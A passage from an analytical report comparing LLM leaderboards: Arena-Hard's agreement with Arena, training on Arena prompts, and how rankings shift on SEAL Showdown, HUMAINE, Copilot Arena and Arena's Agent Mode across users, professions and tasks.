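The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balance because the new set also differs from Arena-Hard in size, judge and baseline. It has three times as many prompts, which should make its confidence intervals over 40% narrower. Changing only the judge, to Llama 3.1 70B, lowered the balanced set's confidence agreement from 84.4% to 66.7%, a drop about twice as large as the set's lead over Arena-Hard.

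### Weaker agreement on newer models

The correlations from 2024 came from models that varied widely in quality. Liu and colleagues found that every judge benchmark and answer-key benchmark they tested for alignment agreed with Arena less than its designers had reported at release. AlpacaEval's correlation with Arena fell to 0.76. They suggest that stronger models are harder to rank. In 2024, applying style control to Arena-Hard had raised its agreement with Arena's style-controlled ranking, but in their test it lowered that agreement slightly, from 0.905 to 0.882.

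The second version of Arena-Hard agreed much less with Arena's rankings in a 2026 test by Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*). They ranked 22 recent models with DeepSeek-V3 as judge, using each of the 22 in turn as the baseline. Kendall's tau with Arena's text ranking averaged 0.48, so about a quarter of model pairs were in opposite orders in the two rankings. In the 2024 paper, tau with the general English ranking was 0.80, which puts a tenth of pairs in opposite orders.

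The choice of baseline explains some of the disagreement. Tau was 0.32 when the baseline was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model, and 0.58 with the best baseline. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts didn't help rank the others. But the baseline is not the main cause, because the baseline-based rankings had an average tau of 0.90 with a ranking in which the same judge compared every pair of models directly. The rest of the disagreement must come from the judge, the prompts, the voters or how closely matched the models are, and the study can't separate their effects.

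Don-Yehiya and colleagues also calculated how many prompts such a test needs. A prompt helps rank two models only if their results against the baseline differ. If the better model comes out ahead on 55% of those prompts, the benchmark needs 617 of them to detect the difference reliably. With an average baseline, results differ on only 54% of prompts, so the full set would need about 1,140. A test that also uses the size of each win needs 930, which is more than the 750 in Arena-Hard's second version.

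Reweighting would make this shortage worse. If the 500 prompts in the original Arena-Hard were reweighted to cut coding's share from 57% to 4.2%, its share in ChatGPT, they would be equivalent to about 234 equally weighted prompts by Kish's formula. A benchmark for consumer chat would need many more everyday prompts, not just different weights.

### Training on Arena's prompts

Developers can also train their models for a skewed set of prompts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* tested this by training three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from the AI company Cohere. The versions had the same amount of training, but Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples, and the rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics and code. With GPT-4o judging answers to Arena-Hard's prompts, their win rates against Llama 3.1 8B were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%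 from first to last. The benefit didn't carry over to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, where the scores were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. LMArena replied that Arena-Hard is a fixed test with an AI judge and is "not representative of Chatbot Arena", and *The Leaderboard Illusion* did not measure a gain on the live leaderboard. But Arena's own team had advertised a 98.6% correlation between the two, which the paper cited as its reason for using Arena-Hard. In later conference slides, Singh, Nan and colleagues kept the result but described the correlation only as high. Both sides have a point, because two tests can rank existing models alike and still respond differently when a developer trains for one of them. The experiment does show that training on a sample of Arena's traffic can raise a model's Arena-Hard score, though some of the gain may come from learning the style of answer that the judge prefers.

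## Comparison across platforms: leaderboards that draw on other users

Reweighting Arena's votes can't add people who never visit the site. Other leaderboards rely on different users, such as contractors with free access to a company's chat application, paid survey participants, and programmers at work in their code editors. Some models rank very differently there than on Arena. These leaderboards also collect and score judgments differently, so the gaps in rank don't measure the effect of prompts alone.

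### SEAL Showdown: votes inside ordinary chats

Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluation services to AI developers, launched SEAL Showdown in September 2025. Its contributors, who do data work for the company, get free use of a chat application with models from many developers. They can use it for work or in private life and switch models at any time. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) explains that the application occasionally asks a user to compare two unlabelled answers in the middle of a chat, one from the model they were already using and one from a rival. The user can skip the comparison, but only before seeing the answers. After a vote, the conversation continues from the winning answer. Arena's battles in direct mode, which began six months after Showdown's launch, also interrupt an existing chat, but Arena draws both models at random.

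Scale AI knows much more about its voters than Arena does, because it verifies them, allows each person one account, and has their CVs. About a third live in Asia, a quarter in North America and a fifth in Europe. Their median age is 31, and only 7.4% are 55 or older. Scale AI reports that 88.6% have a degree, although it counts people still at college. English accounts for 64.8% of prompts, compared with just over half on Arena.

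Most prompts are questions, small talk or requests for a piece of text. Coding makes up 12.4% and reasoning 4.0%. An AI classifier rated most prompts at 3 or below on a five-point difficulty scale, meaning someone with an undergraduate education could answer them. Scale AI concludes that the data closely reflect real-world use, with no strong skew towards enthusiasts.

The second half of that conclusion has some support. About 60% of participants took part in three or fewer battles, and people with fewer than 20 battles accounted for 95.3% of all battles, so a few frequent voters can't dominate the ranking. The first half is doubtful. Coding's 12.4% share is about three times ChatGPT's 4.2% and almost the same as the 13.1% that Caoui found in Arena's English votes. The voters are also young and highly educated, and many of them presumably judge AI answers for pay. Showdown's users therefore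 differ from Arena's but don't represent the public.

### The same models on Showdown and Arena

The table compares Showdown's launch ranking, dated 20 September 2025, with the ranking of 17 October in LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview*. Both sites rank a model by how many others are clearly stronger, so several models can share a rank. LMArena ranked many more models than the 13 listed here, so only the order of these 13 is comparable.

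| Model | Showdown, before style control | Showdown, after style control | Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 3 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 8 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 3 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 6 | 8 | 11 |
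| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 7 | 8 | 29 |
| o3 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 12 | 37 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13 | 12 | 86 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on Showdown, as it did on Arena, until Scale AI applied its style control, which moved it to fourth. Gemini's answers were the longest of any developer's, and adjusting for length alone was enough to cause the drop. The prompts and votes were the same before and after, so Gemini's different ranks in the last two columns are not evidence that everyday requests favor different models than Arena's technical ones.

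Across all 13 models, Showdown's rank correlation with Arena is about 0.67 before Showdown's style control and 0.44 after it. Thirteen models are too few for the exact figures to mean much, but the correction clearly accounts for a good part of the disagreement. Arena also uses style control by default, but it adjusts for the proportional difference in tokens, while Showdown adjusts for the absolute difference and for how long each answer took to load.

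Other differences in the set-up affect particular models. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned plain text without headings or lists, and Scale AI displayed it unchanged. When the company adjusted for formatting alone, o3 rose from ninth to fifth. GPT-4.1 was by far the most used model in the application, so many comparisons began in chats already shaped by its replies, with users who had chosen it. Scale AI's statistical model includes a term for the average advantage of being the current model, but this term may not remove an advantage specific to GPT-4.1.

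### Extended thinking on easy prompts

One Showdown result does depend on the mix of prompts. Scale AI compared Claude models with and without extended thinking head-to-head, grouping the results by prompt difficulty. The thinking versions won more often on hard prompts but had little or no advantage on the rest, and hard prompts were too rare to lift them in the overall ranking. A company whose staff mostly ask hard questions could reasonably prefer the thinking version of a model even if that version ranks lower on Showdown.

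On Arena, the thinking version of each Claude model in the table ranks higher than the plain one, while on Showdown it ranks lower. Harder prompts on Arena could explain this, but so could Showdown's adjustment for loading time, since two of the three pairs were level there before style control. The adjustment lowers the scores of slow models because users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. If the slow answers really were better, the adjustment removes some of the benefit of thinking.

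Outsiders can't settle these questions by reanalysing the votes, as Jung and colleagues did with Arena's, because Scale AI promises not to share them. The policy protects the ranking from developers who might train on the data. Scale AI also withholds similar data from outside parties for 60 days after collection. It can supply that data afterwards, so a developer could still train a model on slightly older requests from similar people.

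### Profession matters within a topic

Scale AI has its users' job titles, so it can study how LLM use varies by profession, which can't be done with Arena's released votes. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) sorted users into 12 professions and analysed 583,043 opening prompts from ordinary chats and 108,176 prompts from battles.

People in different professions asked different questions about the same subject. Health professionals supplied 11% of all health questions, but 24% of those about surgery and only 2.5% of those about sleep and fatigue. Their health questions were also harder, with 61.2% rated highly difficult. Software and IT specialists supplied half of the questions about managing large-scale computing infrastructure, but fewer than a fifth of those about building and running AI models.

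The researchers then tested whether profession also predicts which answers people prefer. They fitted one statistical model to the votes without using profession, and another that let preferences vary by profession. The second would fit better even if profession made no difference, because it has 209 extra terms. In that case, the likelihood-ratio statistic, which measures the improvement, would average 209 and exceed about 244 only 5% of the time. Its value was 392.62, or 304.65 when both models also accounted for the topic of the prompt.

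Holding topic fixed therefore removes about half of the excess over 209. The test assumes that votes are independent, so several votes from one person make the result look somewhat stronger than it is. With so many battles, the test can also detect differences too small to matter to a buyer. But a comparison of 32,535 coding battles suggests that some of the differences are large enough to see. All four of the Claude 4.5 models tested scored noticeably higher with software engineers than with everyone else.

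Those battles would make up 30% of the study's total, compared with the 12.4% coding share in the technical report. Gu and colleagues may have used a broader definition of coding, or the mix may have changed.

The result is a problem for reweighting votes by topic, which works only if users' preferences are alike within each topic. A software company that kept only Arena's coding votes would get a ranking that combines the votes of engineers, students and hobbyists. On Scale AI's platform, software and IT specialists sent only 30% of the technology questions. If the mixture on Arena is similar, the company's engineers could well prefer a different model.

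Engineers may differ because they ask about different programming problems, in which case dividing coding into narrower topics would help. If they instead judge the same answers differently, only weighting by profession would help, and Arena's released votes don't include professions. The study can't separate the two explanations because each person judged answers to their own prompts. The lawyers and doctors in the study also do data work for Scale AI, so they may not be typical of their professions.

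### Recruited participants

Another approach is to choose the voters first and let them bring their own topics. In 2024, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues published an early example, PRISM, a dataset of feedback on language models from sampled participants. The largest successor is HUMAINE, a leaderboard from Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for research. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe HUMAINE's 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain, recruited to fill 22 groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and political affiliation.

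Participants earned £9 an hour and chose their own subject. They sent each message to two unlabelled models at once, for at least three turns, and then named an overall winner or a tie. They also compared the models on four narrower qualities, such as reasoning and communication style. An AI monitor warned people who typed single words or pasted the same message repeatedly. The researchers estimated how voters' preferences varied by group and weighted the groups, rather than the prompts, to match census figures.

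The participants were much closer to the general public than Arena's visitors are likely to be, but their requests differed greatly from ordinary chatbot use. Information-seeking made up 71.5% of their conversations, compared with 21.3% of ChatGPT messages. Personal advice made up 10.5% and technical help 2.4%. The shares that Petrova and colleagues list add up to 89.3%, so writing made up at most about a tenth, compared with 28.1% of ChatGPT messages. Someone paid for a 15-minute conversation may ask about health or sport, the two most common subjects, but is less likely to have a letter that needs editing.

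Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among 28 models, with a 95.6% probability of being the best. DeepSeek-V3-0324 was second, followed by a close group that included Mistral's Magistral Medium, Grok 4 and Grok 3. Gemini was also first on LMArena in October 2025, but DeepSeek-V3-0324 was 36th there and Magistral Medium was 116th.

Magistral was nearly level with Grok 4 on HUMAINE, and a change in the mix of Arena's categories can't explain that success. Magistral ranked between 64th and 87th in each of Arena's seven narrower rankings, while Grok 4 never ranked below 23rd, so Grok 4 would stay far ahead under any weighting of those categories. The cause could be different requests within each category, different voters, or the scoring. HUMAINE's statistical model includes terms for demographic groups but none for answer length or formatting.

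Model rankings varied more by age than by any other characteristic that Petrova and colleagues studied. A model's rank in a given age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Older participants also declared slightly more ties. A leaderboard with few older voters, such as Showdown, would mostly miss older people's preferences.

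Some of the age effect may still come from prompts. Older people might ask more about health and younger ones more about technology, and the analysis doesn't adjust for topic. Small groups also add uncertainty. According to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), HUMAINE's dataset has grown to 174,000 votes on 33 models. In that paper's analysis of 15 of the models, one ethnic group supplied only 1,392 votes, or about 13 for each pair of models.

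HUMAINE covers only two countries and doesn't balance participants by education or income. Its creators also have a commercial interest, since Prolific sells access to the kind of participants they recommend. But the dataset is public, so other researchers can check the rankings or sort the votes by topic.

### Copilot Arena: votes from a code editor

Copilot Arena collected votes without asking anyone to write a prompt. A team that included Arena's founders built it as a free extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. As a programmer typed, it showed two suggestions for continuing the code, one above the other. Pressing Tab accepted the upper suggestion, and pressing Shift+Tab accepted the lower one. The programmer could also ignore both and keep typing. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 11,604 votes from 1,642 users over three months.

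The models' input was the code around the cursor. Half of these inputs were longer than about 1,600 characters, and the longest 5% exceeded 18,000, compared with 7,800 for coding prompts on Arena. Most required a model to fill a gap between existing pieces of code, but only 2.6% of Arena's coding prompts did so, and only 40% contained any code. People in a chat window were more likely to ask for an explanation or the right command.

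The rankings of the ten models differed accordingly. Copilot Arena's rank correlation was 0.48 with Arena's general list and 0.62 with Arena's coding list. Restricting Arena's votes to coding brought its ranking closer to the one from working programmers, but the two still differed considerably. Both correlations are rough estimates because they are based on so few models.

The type of programming task affected the results more than the programming language did. Chi and colleagues counted a change of more than 16.6 percentage points in a win rate as substantial. Win rates changed by that much for 14 of the 45 pairs of models between work on websites or their servers and the design of algorithms, but for only three pairs between Python and all other languages. Many coding benchmarks consist of algorithm puzzles, which made up 18% of the tasks in this study. Some of the changes must be due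 to chance, since an average pair had about 260 votes before the researchers divided them by task or language.

The format favours some models for reasons unrelated to the prompts. Most chat models write from start to finish, and at first they filled gaps in code poorly. The researchers had them repeat some of the surrounding code and then removed the overlap, which raised Llama 3.1 70B's score on a gap-filling test from 7.4% to 49%. A different workaround might have produced a different ranking. Copilot Arena is also out of date. By October 2025, its ranking had not changed for 141 days and still contained only models from 2024.

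### Arena's Agent Mode

In 2026 Arena added Agent Mode, in which a model can search the web, run commands and create files to complete multi-step tasks. The users come from Arena's own website, but they ask for different things. Of the 160,480 tasks Arena counted in one week, 17.5% were writing code, 10.8% research, 10.6% planning and 8.9% fixing code. Most opening messages asked the model to do a whole job, such as building a website, rather than give advice. In a later count of more than 1.7 million sessions, 69.1% of tasks were classed as office work, 39.0% as general chat and 38.8% as code, which in Arena's categories includes data analysis and automation. Many tasks fell into more than one category.

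The leaderboard, launched in June 2026, scores models on what happens in users' sessions instead of on votes between two answers. Arena picks a model at random for each session and records whether the user marks the task as done, whether they praise or complain, how well the model responds to corrections, and how often its commands fail because of its own mistakes. A model's score shows how much better or worse these outcomes are than with an average model. Random assignment gives every model roughly the same mix of opening tasks. Arena's *Empowering Users to Get More Done With Agent Mode* also stresses that the data involve no paid evaluators or curated prompts.

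On 22 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first in Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), the agent ranking for code, 107 points ahead of the next model, while Gemini 4 Carbon ranked seventh. On the text leaderboard that day, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first and Claude Fable 5.2 eighth. Both models ran at the same settings on the two lists. Subject matter doesn't explain the reversal either, because Gemini 4 Carbon also led the text ranking for software prompts, where Claude Fable 5.2 was outside the top 15.

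The different measure of success can't be the whole explanation either, because Claude Fable 5.2 ranked second and Gemini 4 Carbon sixth when the only measure was whether users marked coding tasks as done. The most likely remaining cause is the kind of work, since a model that explains code well in a chat may be worse at building and testing a program. Users may also judge a finished program by whether it runs, and a chat answer by how it reads.

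Price matters more to a buyer than to Arena's visitors, who use the models for free. The median coding task cost $33.11 and took an hour with Claude Fable 5.2, compared with $2.17 and 17 minutes with Gemini 4 Carbon. Someone paying for each task might reasonably choose Gemini.

Model rankings also differ by type of task within Agent Mode, where the scoring method stays the same. In August, Claude Opus 4.7 was eighth overall but third for chat among 13 selected models. On the full leaderboard, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna each ranked more than 20 places lower for chat than for code. Comparisons over time are less reliable because in autumn 2026 Arena redefined how it scores responses to corrections and failed commands. The change for failed commands moved many models in that measure's ranking, although the tasks and models stayed the same.
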